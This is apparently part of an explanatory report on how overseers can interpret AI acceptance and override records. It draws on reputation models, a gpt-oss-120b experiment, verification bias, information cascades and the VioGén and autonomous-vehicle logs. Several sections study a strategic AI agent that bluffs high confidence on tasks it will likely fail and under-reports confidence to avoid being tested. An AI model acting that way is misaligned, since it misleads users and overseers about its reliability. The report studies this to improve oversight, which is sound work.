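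- Exactly on the boundary, she is indifferent after a high report and may delegate some of the time.

### Why honest reporting is not an equilibrium

In the last round, a strategic agent with a hard task earns the fee by bluffing and has no future reputation to lose.

In the first round, the user's trust lets the agent bluff and earn the fee without harming its reputation. If she expects honest reports, she believes that every high report comes from an easy task. If the task fails, she assumes it was one of the 10% of easy tasks that go wrong, so she does not take the failure as evidence of dishonesty.

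A truthful low report is worse for the agent than that comparison suggests, because it lowers the user's opinion of the agent's ability. Suppose half of all agents find 80% of tasks easy and the other half find 40% easy, which gives the average of 60%. If the user expects honesty, a high report raises the chance that the agent is in the abler half from 50% to 67%, and a low report reduces it to 25%. After a low report, the user would need to put the chance that the agent is honest at 50%, instead of 25%, before trusting it in the next round.

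Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium in either round if they exclude last-round equilibria that are worse for both players than another available one. Without this restriction, strategic agents can report honestly in the first round, but only if they gain the same from either report.

### How much a strategic agent bluffs

The table shows what the user should conclude after the first round if she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the agent is honest and a 50% chance that it has high ability, and if every strategic agent bluffs on every hard task.

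| What the user sees | Chance agent is honest | Chance agent is able |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| High report, then success | 45% | 63% |
| High report, then failure | 15% | 38% |
| Low report, no outcome | 100% | 25% |

A success raises the human's opinion of the agent's ability but slightly lowers her opinion of its honesty, because strategic agents make more high reports. A failure puts the agent in the distrust region, so it earns nothing in the second round.

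A strategic agent with a hard task therefore weighs a certain fee now against a 70% chance of losing the next one. If the first fee matters to it more than 70% as much as the second, it always bluffs. If it is more patient, neither always bluffing nor always being honest is an equilibrium. In the example, it bluffs on 29% of hard tasks, and the user forgives some failures. If the first fee matters 35% as much as the second, she forgives half of them. Making the agent still more patient changes how often she forgives but not how often it bluffs.

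In this model, the agent bluffs more when the user trusts it more. The patient agent's bluffing rate rises from 29% when the user thinks it is 50% likely to be honest to 43% at 60% and 67% at 70%. At about 78% and above, its reputation survives a failure, so it bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is.

### Turning down work to avoid a test

The user sees outcomes only when she delegates, so an agent can hide its weaknesses by getting her to refuse. On a hard task, it can do this honestly by reporting low confidence. The same motive could lead it to under-report its confidence on an easy task.

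Arghal and colleagues prove that under-reporting never matters in equilibrium against a user who delegates only on high reports. In the table, a low report proves the agent's honesty and guarantees the next fee, while a high report on an easy task carries a 10% risk of a visible failure. An agent that valued the current fee at less than a tenth of the next one would therefore gain by falsely reporting low. But an agent that patient would also stop bluffing on every hard task, and the user would then forgive enough failures to make a high report on an easy task worthwhile again.

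It can occur if the user interprets the reports backwards, treating low confidence as at least as good a sign of an easy task as high confidence. Strategic agents then report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some hard ones, where a refusal spares them a likely failure. Honest agents still report high confidence on easy tasks and low confidence on hard ones, so this is possible only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest. If she thinks 25% are honest, for example, strategic agents must report high confidence on at least a third of hard tasks.

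An overseer who sees an AI decline a task therefore can't always tell whether it is being candid or hiding something. Avoiding a test doesn't prove bad intent either, since the cautious advisers in Lukyanov and colleagues' model also did this.

### One failure, two explanations

In the table, a failed high report lowers the user's estimates of both honesty and ability. How much of the failure she should attribute to dishonesty depends on how often she thinks strategic agents bluff. If she thought they never bluffed, she would expect both honest and strategic agents to fail after 10% of high reports, so a failure would not change her estimate of honesty (a likelihood ratio of 1).

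The model also assumes that every agent knows its true chance of success, which makes the problem easier than it usually is. A real AI may sincerely report high confidence because it is poor at judging its own work. When it mistakes a hard task for an easy one, it reports high confidence and fails 70% of the time, as does a strategic agent that recognises the hard task and bluffs. A user who sees only the report and the failure cannot tell whether the agent was mistaken or bluffing.

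Seeing more failures of the same kind would not help distinguish a sincerely overconfident agent from a strategically overconfident one if both made overconfident reports equally often. Changing the incentive would help, because strategic overconfidence should shrink when the agent gains nothing from being accepted, while sincere overconfidence should remain.

### A language model plays the agent

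Arghal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model, as the agent. To rule out sincere overconfidence, they told it its true chance of success on each task, either 85% or 15%. The prompt explained the payoffs, described the user as rational and updating by Bayes' rule, and told the model that it was a strategic agent of high ability. Before reporting, the model had to state its expected payoffs in this round and the next for each possible report.

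The researchers tested 100 combinations of the user's beliefs about honesty, the user's beliefs about ability, and the weight on the first round. They ran each combination 20 times with an easy task and 20 times with a hard one, and got 3,999 valid answers. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of those it had been told it would probably complete.

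The AI bluffed less than the theory predicts. Where bluffing on every hard task was the only equilibrium, it bluffed 72% of the time. When its stated payoffs for the two reports differed, it chose the report with the higher payoff in 95% of cases, so the shortfall came mainly from its expectations about the user. On average, it estimated a 68% chance that she would delegate after a high report, when she was certain to do so. It also bluffed more when the first round mattered more, even when a failure could not have cost it the next fee.

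A second experiment used real mathematics questions, and the model had to judge its own chances. It answered each question twice, once with no game and once as the agent.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Correct answers when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

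The model was overconfident even when it had nothing to gain, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy doubled in the game. Some of the increase came from an unexplained drop in accuracy. But the model's confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right, so it was less useful to a user deciding which ones to accept.

### What the bluffing costs

Bluffing can hurt users even when they know about it. In the worked example, where only 10% of agents are honest, a user earns 6 per task with no agent and would earn 7.2 if all agents were honest. If strategic agents always bluff and she takes reports at face value, she earns 5.76, which is 1.44 less than with honest agents. If she knows that they bluff, she does every task herself and earns 6. This recovers 0.24 of the loss, but she still loses the other 1.2 because she can't tell from the reports which tasks to delegate.

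Arghal and colleagues applied the same accounting to the language model's measured reports. A user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of the possible gains from delegation, and 71% of that loss came from lost information. Even a user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed would therefore miss roughly half of the possible gains. If every agent were strategic, a trusting user would do better without the agents unless at least 64% of them had high ability.

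These losses were calculated using a formula in place of a user. The calculation covers two rounds, but the researchers measured the model's reports only in the first and assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second. About two thirds of the trusting user's loss occurs in the second round.

The experiments show what one model did when its prompt gave it the goal of being accepted and said that a strategic agent's report need not be true. They do not show that AI systems in ordinary use want to be accepted. The model claimed high confidence on 56% to 86% of hard tasks, depending on which of five versions of the prompt it received. In a smaller test, it bluffed about 11 percentage points less often when the researchers told it that it had low ability. People might also respond differently from the formula. They might give up on an agent after one bad failure, or keep delegating because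 checking is tiresome.

### Honest advisers who lie to look honest

Suspicion can also distort an honest adviser's behaviour. Morris considers an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision-maker but may look biased. In one example, an investor suspects that a financial adviser is trying to offload surplus stock. The stock is equally likely to be a good or a bad purchase. A biased adviser always says "buy", while an honest one has information that is right, say, 90% of the time.

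If honest advisers told the truth, "don't buy" would prove that an adviser is honest. "Buy" would count against the adviser even if it turned out to be right, because an honest adviser correctly says "buy" in 45% of cases and a biased one in 50%. An investor who initially saw a 50% chance that the adviser was honest would lower it to 47% after a correct "buy" and to 9% after a wrong one.

The honest adviser cares about her reputation because she wants the investor to listen next time. In a final round, if he thought there was a 50% chance that she was honest, her "buy" would lead him to put the chance that the stock was good at 63%. If he thought there was a 90% chance that she was honest, he would put it at 83%. She may therefore say "don't buy" now about a stock she believes in. Morris proves that if she cares enough about her later advice, the investor learns nothing from the first round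 in any equilibrium. Concern for reputation also restrains biased advisers and helps the investor identify them, and these benefits can be larger or smaller than the damage.

### The mechanic nobody hires

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that an expert's wish to look good, in this case a car mechanic's, can destroy the whole value of the expert's services. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) presents the argument in a form that is easy to follow with numbers.

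Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The customer's payoff is 1 from the right repair and -2 from the wrong one. An honest mechanic has the same payoffs as the customer, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Each customer comes only once and knows what repairs earlier customers got, but not whether they needed them.

Suppose 10% of mechanics are bad. An honest mechanic who does the right repair replaces half of all engines, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad. A customer is willing to hire him as long as those odds are at most 2 to 1. Starting from 1 to 9, they reach 16 to 9 after four replacements in a row and 32 to 9 after five. A fifth replacement would therefore end his career, and the argument proceeds from there:

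1. After four replacements, an honest mechanic sees a car that needs an engine. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses 2 now but proves that he isn't bad. If customers always hire a mechanic they know to be honest, this pays whenever the future has a weight of at least 75% in his total payoff.
2. The next customer can work this out. She expects a tune-up from an honest mechanic whatever her car needs, which is wrong half the time and worth −0.5 to her. A bad mechanic is also worth −0.5, so she stays away.
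3. Four replacements are now enough to end his career, so he is tempted to do the wrong repair after three. Customers then stay away after three, and the same reasoning continues back to the first customer.

Nobody ever hires the mechanic, even though nine mechanics in ten are honest and want to do the right repair. A smaller share of bad mechanics lengthens the chain but doesn't change the result. If we drop the assumption that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be honest, some hiring is possible, but the honest mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as he becomes more patient.

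A coding agent could be in the same position if users suspected it of recommending expensive rewrites to earn fees. An honest agent might then propose a small patch even when the program needed a rewrite. The user would accept the patch, and an observer would count that acceptance as a sign of the agent's good intent.

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identify three features that cause the problem. First, customers can stay away, which hides what the expert would have done. Second, any behaviour that would make them want to hire him sometimes produces a signal that looks bad. Third, he can make that signal rarer by doing something that doesn't help them. The result can fail if enough experts do the right thing regardless of their reputation. With the numbers above, customers always hire if more than a third of mechanics do this. An AI that reliably ignored its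 own reputation would serve as such an expert if users had reason to believe it existed.

Ely and Välimäki also find that the losses can be avoided when customers have long-run objectives too. A company that uses one coding agent for years can gain from paying for a doubtful rewrite and learning whether it was necessary, whereas a one-time customer can't. Evidence about necessity would also remove the honest expert's dilemma. Both types of mechanic replace an engine that needs replacing, so a replacement known to have been necessary has a likelihood ratio of 1.

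Repeat business may do little to improve experts' service without such evidence. For *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, Schneider (2012) took a test car to garages undercover, sometimes as a one-time customer and sometimes as one likely to return. Unnecessary and missed repairs were both widespread, and the prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve the results.

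## What is learned over many decisions, and by many overseers

The mechanic's customers never found out whether a repair had been necessary. An overseer who works with the same AI for years learns how some of its advice turned out, but her own choices determine which advice. If she has colleagues, she can also learn from what they accept and override. Both kinds of learning can fail even when everyone only wants the right answer.

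### One doctor, one machine and many biopsies

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models an overseer who supervises a machine over a long series of tasks, using biopsies as the example. For each patient, the machine predicts cancer or no cancer, and the doctor forms her own impression. She considers both before deciding whether to do a biopsy. She doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is at predicting cancer.

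The doctor learns whether the machine was right only if she does the biopsy, and she then updates her belief about the machine by Bayes' rule. Otherwise her belief stays the same. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias. Her belief about the machine affects whom she biopsies, and therefore what she can learn next.

For example, suppose the doctor's impression is right for 80% of patients with cancer and 80% of those without. A better machine would be right for 90% of each group, and a worse one for 70%. In her clinic 20% of patients have cancer, and a biopsy is worthwhile if the chance of cancer is at least 20%. She does best to follow the machine if she thinks it is more likely to be the better one. Otherwise she should follow her own impression and override the machine whenever they disagree.

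Each correct prediction multiplies the odds that the machine is the better one by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, while each wrong one multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or a third. It takes more than four correct predictions to offset a mistake, so the overseer's confidence rises on average only if the machine is right in more than 81% of the cases she verifies.

### Always ignoring the machine, or always following it

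De Véricourt and Gurkan start with two benchmarks. In the first, the doctor decides on her own impression alone and uses the biopsy results only to check the machine. She sees the machine both flag and clear patients she had suspected. The better machine is right in 90% of these cases and the worse one in 70%. Because 81% lies between these figures, she eventually learns which machine she has. This holds for any accuracies in the model.

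In the second benchmark she never overrides, so she biopsies only the patients the machine flags. She sees all its false alarms but none of the healthy patients it cleared. Her conclusion then depends on how common cancer is. The table adds a second clinic, where 70% of patients have cancer and the biopsy is risky enough that it is justified only when the chance of cancer is at least 70%.

| Patients with cancer | Machine | Flagged patients who have cancer | Her conclusion if she always follows it | Her conclusion if she can override |
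|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Better | 69% | It is worse | She never settles |
| 20% | Worse | 37% | It is worse | It is worse |
| 70% | Better | 95% | It is better | It is better |
| 70% | Worse | 84% | It is better | Either, depending on luck |

A doctor who always follows the machine is sure to reach the right conclusion only if between 33% and 65% of patients have cancer. Below that range, even the better machine's flags are wrong too often to convince her, and above it, even the worse machine's flags are usually right.

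### Hesitating forever

A doctor who can override moves between these two benchmarks as her belief changes. Suppose the first clinic has the better machine and she is 60% confident of this. She follows the machine, and a biopsy on a patient it flagged finds nothing. Her confidence drops to 33%, so she goes back to relying on her own impressions. She now sees the machine's predictions for patients she chose herself, and those predictions are usually right. Three correct predictions in a row bring her confidence to 52%, and she starts following the machine again.

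She never stops switching between following the machine and overriding it, because the evidence she collects makes it look worse on average while she follows it and better while she overrides it. de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this happens with a machine that is better than she is whenever the condition is rare enough, here 33% or less. With the numbers above, she would follow the machine for about 47% of patients in the long run, and her decisions would be right 85% of the time instead of the 90% she would reach by always following it.

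Her override rate would alternate between zero and 26% of patients, although neither she nor the machine had changed. A developer looking at one month could easily conclude that an update had made the machine worse. A manager might attribute the overrides to a dislike of machines. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), a press release about the research, notes that repeated overriding need not come from mistrust.

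### Wrongly concluding that the machine is better

Suppose the second clinic has the worse machine. If the doctor's confidence in it is below 50%, she follows her own impressions, finds it wrong in 30% of the cases she verifies, and tends to lose confidence. If her confidence is above 50%, she follows it and finds cancer in 84% of the patients it flags, so her confidence tends to rise.

Early luck therefore matters a great deal. If she starts at 60% and the first flagged patient turns out to be healthy, she drops to 33% and may never follow the machine again. If the first five flagged patients all have cancer, she reaches 84%, and a false alarm after that only lowers her to 64%. She may then never override the machine, even if it is the worse one. Her acceptances would be sincere, but they would mislead an observer who took them as the judgment of an experienced user.

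The problem can be worse if the machine complements the doctor instead of being simply better or worse than she is. De Véricourt and Gurkan compare two such machines. The first rarely misses cancer but raises many false alarms, so she should do a biopsy only if she suspects cancer and the machine flags it. The second raises few false alarms but misses more cancers, so either her suspicion or a flag is enough. Once she starts requiring both, she finds out whether the machine was right only when it flags a patient. The first machine is more likely to raise any flag, right or wrong. If she has the second, nothing she sees can therefore correct her, and she will go on missing cancers that only she or only the machine had spotted.

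### Mistrust can help or harm

In one of De Véricourt and Gurkan's two models of mistrust, the doctor gives her own impression extra weight when deciding. Within limits, the extra weight changes when she overrides the AI, but not the conditions under which she fails to learn.

In the second case, the doctor gives extra weight to the machine's mistakes when updating her belief. This can protect her from a worse machine. In the second clinic, counting each mistake as 1.25 mistakes is enough to ensure that she eventually rejects the worse machine, and it would not stop her from recognising a better one. But in the first clinic, a doctor who counts each mistake as more than about 2.1 mistakes stops hesitating and rejects the better machine for good. An observer could not tell from her overrides alone whether she had rejected the better machine or the worse one.

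### What the doctor misses in the patients she sends home

Both failures disappear if the doctor learns the outcome for every patient, whatever she decided. She can't biopsy everyone, but some patients' later records would show whether they had cancer.

Even without those outcomes, she could learn from the patients she sent home. In the first clinic, she and the better machine would both clear 58% of patients, while she and the worse one would both clear 46%. Each patient they both clear therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.26 in favour of the better machine. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that an overseer who also updates on such cases always learns the truth eventually. With these numbers, giving the cases about a third of their full weight is enough for her to recognise the better machine.

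Developers face the same gap when they train a model on selective labels, which are outcomes that depend on earlier decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives loans, bail and admissions as examples, and describes training only on the accepted cases as a naive solution. An AI that tends to avoid tests could also exploit the gap, like the agent that turned down tasks it might fail.

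### Reviewers who copy one another

People also learn about AI tools from their colleagues. In the small interview study *Beyond Training* (2025), six of ten workers had learned to use Microsoft's Copilot mainly from their peers, and seven had ignored the official training videos. One said the team was testing a tool because others were testing it.

An overseer learns less from a colleague's choice than she would from the colleague's reasons. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide in turn and see what earlier people chose but not what they knew. An informational cascade begins when someone does best to follow the earlier choices whatever her own information suggests. Nobody in this model copies others to protect a reputation, as Scharfstein and Stein's managers do.

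Suppose each clinic in a series has a reviewer who decides whether to accept the same eardrum classifier or override it, in which case the clinic disregards its diagnoses. The classifier is equally likely to be good or bad. Each reviewer privately tests it on a few patients, and the result correctly shows whether it is good or bad 70% of the time.

1. The first reviewer follows her own test.
2. The second can infer the first one's result. If her own result agrees, she makes the same choice. If it doesn't, the two cancel out and she flips a coin.
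3. If the first two both accepted, the third accepts whatever her own test showed.

If the classifier is good, the first two reviewers both accept with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 59.5%. If it is bad, the probability is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 19.5%. Their acceptances therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 3.1, which raises the third reviewer's estimate that the classifier is good from 50% to 75%. A bad result in her own test lowers it only to 57%, so she still accepts.

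Two overrides in a row start a cascade of overrides in the same way. If the first two reviewers disagree, which happens 21% of the time, the third is in the same position as the first and the process starts again. A cascade eventually forms, and about 25% of cascades are wrong (0.195/(0.595 + 0.195)).

This is hardly better than the 30% error rate of a reviewer who tests the classifier alone. If 11 reviewers had shared their test results and followed the majority result, they would have been wrong only 8% of the time.

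In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) gives a more extreme example. A hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants, and restaurant A starts with a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine of them have private information in favour of B, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information cancels out the first's, so she goes by the 51% and chooses A. Everyone after her also chooses A. Her choice is right given what she knows, but the others can't learn her information from it. Banerjee calls this the herd externality.

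### How much a long run of acceptances is worth

Once a cascade has begun, a reviewer accepts the classifier whether her test went well or badly. Her acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the next reviewer learns nothing from it. A thousand acceptances provide no more evidence than the first two, so an observer should put the chance that the classifier is good at 75%. If he mistook ten acceptances for ten independent favourable tests, he would put it at 99.98%.

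This problem differs from the one with the coding agent's 500 acceptances, where the engineer might have been unable to see the harm. Here, every reviewer may have seen something useful in her own test, but those with bad results accepted anyway and so didn't reveal them.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), reports similar behaviour in practice. Patients have refused good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. In field experiments, professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own information.

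### What an override in the middle of a cascade shows

An ordinary reviewer who reasons correctly never overrides during a cascade of acceptances. A reviewer who does override either had stronger evidence than the others or made an error.

In the example, a reviewer overrides after a bad result if her test is right more than 75% of the time. Suppose everyone knows that one reviewer's test is right 90% of the time. Her override lowers the chance that the classifier is good from 75% to 25%. The next ordinary reviewer would then override even after a good result, so a single override reverses the cascade. If the better-informed reviewer's test were right only 80% of the time, her override would lower the chance to 43%, and the next ordinary reviewer would follow her own test result.

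The other reviewers may not know why she overrode. Suppose that from the third reviewer on, 2% of reviewers have a test that is right 90% of the time, 1% override by mistake, and the rest are ordinary. The probability of an override is then 2.8% if the classifier is bad and 1.2% if it is good. An unexplained override has a likelihood ratio of 2.3 in favour of the classifier being bad, about the same as one ordinary test. This is enough to make the next reviewer use her own result. If 10% of reviewers overrode by mistake, the ratio would be under 1.2 and the cascade would continue.

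In this mixed group, a long run of acceptances provides a little information, because a reviewer with a better test might have ended it with an override. About 52 further acceptances provide as much information as one ordinary test. After about 67, even the best-informed reviewers would ignore a bad test result, so an observer would again learn nothing from acceptances.

### Breaking a cascade

A cascade rests on so little evidence that even weak public information can break it. After any number of acceptances, an unfavourable public report on the classifier would make reviewers use their own tests again, even if such reports were right only 57% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasional public information when private information is right 75% of the time. Without public information, 81% of groups are in the correct cascade by the thousandth person. This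 rises to 86% with an average of one public release per thousand people, and to 98% with ten.

Patients' outcomes could provide this information, but only where a clinic uses the classifier. A bad classifier's mistakes will start to show if every reviewer has accepted it, but nobody sees how a good one would have performed if every reviewer has overridden it, just as the doctor never sees the results of biopsies she didn't do. A wrong cascade of overrides may therefore last longer than a wrong cascade of acceptances.

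Another remedy is to have the first few reviewers decide without seeing anyone else's choice. Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know their place in the queue may all agree to such a rule. If the first three clinics decide independently, the share of wrong cascades falls from 25% to 18%. If the first eleven do, it falls to 7%. But the early reviewers lose the chance to learn from one another.

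Reviewers could share their test results as well as their choices. The survey explains that people who can see all of one another's information eventually settle on the right choice. Shared experience can even inform people who have none of their own. In simulations for *How trust networks shape students' opinions* (2025), students who avoided an AI assistant worked out how good it was faster than those who used it, because the avoiders learned from an average across their network while the users reacted to their own erratic results.

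Habits of checking can also spread between colleagues. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) applies ideas from this literature to whether people verify an AI's output. It draws on an older result that the same group can settle into more than one stable pattern of behaviour if its members influence each other strongly enough.

### When everyone has seen the same AI's answer

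The order in which people decide also affects how often they are right. Suppose the first reviewer's test is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time. Every later reviewer should then defer to the first, whatever her own test shows, and so will be right 71% of the time. If the first reviewer's test were right only 69% of the time, the second would rely on her own, and later reviewers would end up in the correct cascade about 80% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone from the third person on is better off if the first is slightly less accurate than the others rather than slightly more.

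An AI whose answer everybody sees has the same effect as that first reviewer. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds such an AI to the cascade model. Its example is social media users judging in turn whether a news story is true, but the model applies equally to doctors reading the same image one after another. If the AI is at least as accurate as one person's unaided impression, the first person should follow it regardless of her own impression, and so should everyone after her. If the AI is right 85% of the time, its answer is then still only 85% likely to be right after a hundred people have agreed with it.

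This condition often holds. The eardrum classifier, for example, was more accurate than even the professors. If a series of professors reasoned this way about the same image, they would all accept its answer, so a second opinion would provide no check on it. In the study, the professors did not always defer, so their decisions would have revealed some of their private information to a colleague.

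Whether this deference is harmful depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose people's own impressions are right 70% of the time. A group that follows the AI from the start accepts all of its answers, right or wrong. A group that treats the AI's answer as weaker evidence than a personal impression keeps 89% of the AI's right answers and corrects 62% of its wrong ones. Lu and colleagues' formula implies that the second group is right more often unless the AI's accuracy is above 84.5%. This threshold is higher if accepting a false story is worse than rejecting a true one.

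### What people did with a shared AI answer

Lu and colleagues compared the model with data from an earlier experiment that included 480 sequences of 11 people judging a news story. Each person recorded a first judgment before seeing what the others had decided, then gave a final one that the next person could see. A third of the sequences had no AI. In another third, people saw an AI's verdict before making their first judgment, and in the rest, they saw it afterwards.

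The AI was right 75% of the time and people's unaided impressions were right only 51.5% of the time, so people should have followed the AI immediately, but most did not. When they saw the AI's verdict after making their own first judgment, they gave it, on average, about half the weight of that judgment and as much weight as about 3.5 earlier people's judgments. When they saw the AI's verdict first, they gave it as much weight as about six earlier people's judgments. A minority gave the AI more weight than their own impression, which starts a cascade.

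Because people were stubborn, their decisions continued to reflect their own impressions, but these were barely better than guesses. By the same formula, a group that gave such an AI less weight than a personal impression would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 75% if it followed the AI. Independent judgments are useful to later observers only if the people making them have relevant information.

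When the AI was wrong, the groups that saw its verdict reached the right consensus well under half the time. Lu and colleagues simulated two remedies. Showing different people answers from different AI systems helped across a wide range of conditions, because the systems did not all make the same mistakes. Sending a case to an expert when agreement is slow to form helped mainly when people were still using their own impressions. Slow agreement is a sign that the AI may be wrong, since people's impressions contradict a wrong AI more often than a right one.

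### Tests that can prove only a fault

Reviewers can also pay for better evidence. *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2025) considers firms that use machines of the same design and decide in turn whether to replace them. Each firm has a private impression that is right 75% of the time. It can also run a public test, which finds a fault half the time if there is one and never if there isn't. A firm that proves a fault earns a bounty, like those software companies pay for reported bugs.

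If a faulty AI tool takes the place of the faulty machine, replacing it corresponds to an override and keeping it to an acceptance. The faulty and sound designs are equally likely at first, and the results are:

| | Wrong cascade of overrides (sound tool) | Wrong cascade of acceptances (faulty tool) |
|---|---|---|
| No test available | 31% | 8% |
| Test available | 0% | 14% |

The test prevents reviewers from wrongly abandoning a sound tool, but it makes them more likely to keep a faulty one. Without the test, a first reviewer with a bad impression of the tool would override, and everyone else would follow. The bounty leads her to investigate first. If the test finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls from 75% to 60%, and two good impressions in a row are then enough to start a cascade of acceptances.

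Averaged over sound and faulty tools, the error rate still falls from 19% to 7%. The risk of keeping a faulty tool does not always rise, either. In another of Cheredina and Lukyanov's examples, a test with a small bounty lowers that risk from 14% to 11%, but doubling the bounty raises it to 12.5%. With the larger bounty, more reviewers prove the fault, but more of the tests that find nothing also lead later reviewers to accept.

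## How to collect override records that can be interpreted

Many organisations have a log of which AI proposals people accepted and which they overrode, but no public test that can prove the AI tool faulty. The log often doesn't record who turned out to be right. Several explanations usually fit such a log, and choosing between them takes extra information that someone has to plan to collect.

### Police who keep a risk score 95% of the time

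Spanish police use a system called VioGén to decide how much protection to give a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form of risk indicators, and the software converts the answers into a risk level. The officer then sees the level and can keep or raise it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that officers followed the system in 95% of cases. The EDPS comments that this may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about whether officers were using their own judgment.

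The EDPS credits the figure to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022), but the auditors never obtained the official dataset and took the number from a 2014 publication by Zurita Bayona. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that officials still put acceptance at about 95% in 2024.

At least four explanations fit a rate of 95%:

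- The risk levels are usually right.
- Officers defer to the software, perhaps because they are busy. Eticas cites an observation that they relied on it more when the pandemic increased their workload.
- Officers disagree but can't act on it, because the rules never let them lower a level. Suppose the level is too low in 5% of cases and too high in 15%. An officer who noticed every mistake would raise 5% of levels and keep the other 95%, including the 15% that she knew were too high.
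- Officers disagree while filling in the form. Under the current rules, in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), they can complete it as often as necessary before the police report goes to the court, and only the last version goes into that report. An officer who finds the level too low could change a doubtful answer from "don't know" to "yes". The final record would then show an acceptance.

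Outcomes are limited evidence of whether an officer was right to accept or override a rating. The Star reports that about 8% of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, later reported further harm. Some harm is expected even when a low rating is correct, so a new assault doesn't prove that the officer should have raised the level. Each level also comes with compulsory protection measures, so if an officer raises a level and nothing happens, either the danger was never there or the protection worked.

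The same article says that a judicial review examined the killings of 98 women, 55 of whom (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk. In Eticas's figures for 2021, 87% of active cases were at those two levels. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods, but it suggests that the score contained some information about danger. It doesn't show whether the officers added any information of their own.

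### Takeovers on the road and approvals on the screen

California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, which include a safety driver taking over from the software. A high or low rate could reflect how well the software drives, how readily drivers step in or how difficult the roads are, which can change when a company moves to a new test area.

A change in the mix of roads can by itself look like rapid progress. Suppose drivers take over once per 1,000 miles in a city centre and once per 20,000 miles in the suburbs. A company that splits its test miles equally between the two will report one takeover per 1,900 miles. If it moves to 10% city and 90% suburbs, it will report one per 6,900 miles with the same software and drivers.

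According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, companies also don't have to report disengagements when they operate under a deployment permit. A company that moves its most familiar routes from testing to deployment therefore removes them from the record, and its reported disengagement rate could rise because only the harder driving is left.

The department proposed replacing these reports with measures of safety-relevant events, and it announced a comprehensive update of its rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* lists expanded reporting on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. These data describe what happened on the road, so they can be interpreted without working out why a driver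 intervened. However, collision counts leave out any collision that a driver prevented by taking over.

Coding agents produce a different kind of record because the person who approves an agent's actions is usually also the person who wants the work done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention. But the log of approvals would look the same if a user approved everything because the agent worked on a copy she could discard, or because she planned to read all the changes at the end.

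Interruptions are just as hard to interpret. A user may stop an agent because it has made a mistake, because she has remembered information it needs, or because she has changed her mind. If she switches to automatic approval, interrupting becomes her only way to object, so she may interrupt more often even if she trusts the agent more. An observer also needs to know what rule determines when the agent asks for approval, since the same answer can mean different things under different rules.

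Mitchell and colleagues warn that training could reinforce poor oversight. If a developer treats every approval as a sign of good work, training will also reward the agent for work that tired users approved without reading.

### Recording the overseer's judgment first

An organisation can separate agreement from deference by having the overseer record her own answer before she sees the AI's. For example, two clinics might each override 49 of 1,000 AI classifications, a rate of 4.9%. In the first clinic, the doctors' initial answers differed from the AI's in 60 cases, and they switched to the AI's answer in 11 of them. In the second, the initial answers differed in 300 cases, and the doctors switched in 251, so about a quarter of that clinic's acceptances were cases in which the doctor had initially disagreed with the AI.

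Independent agreement is also better evidence about the patient. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the AI is right 90% of the time, the doctor alone is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that the AI is right rises to 97% if her first answer matches the AI's and falls to 69% if it doesn't. If she accepts whatever the AI proposes, the chance stays at 90%.

An answer that an operator gives after seeing the AI's can't show what she would have decided without it. The EDPS describes a 2023 study of 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms, in which accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The EDPS proposes that auditors consider whether operators should record a decision before seeing the system's.

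The main drawback of having the overseer decide before she sees the AI's answer is the time it takes, because she has to do the whole task herself. She could do this for a random tenth of cases and see the AI's answer immediately in the rest. This method won't work in an emergency, and a programmer can't write a whole program just to find out whether she agrees with the agent's version, but she could note beforehand which files a change should affect and which tests it should pass.

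In VioGén, an officer could write down a risk level before the software calculates one, but the software calculates its level from her own answers to the form. A match between the two levels would therefore partly reflect her agreement with herself.

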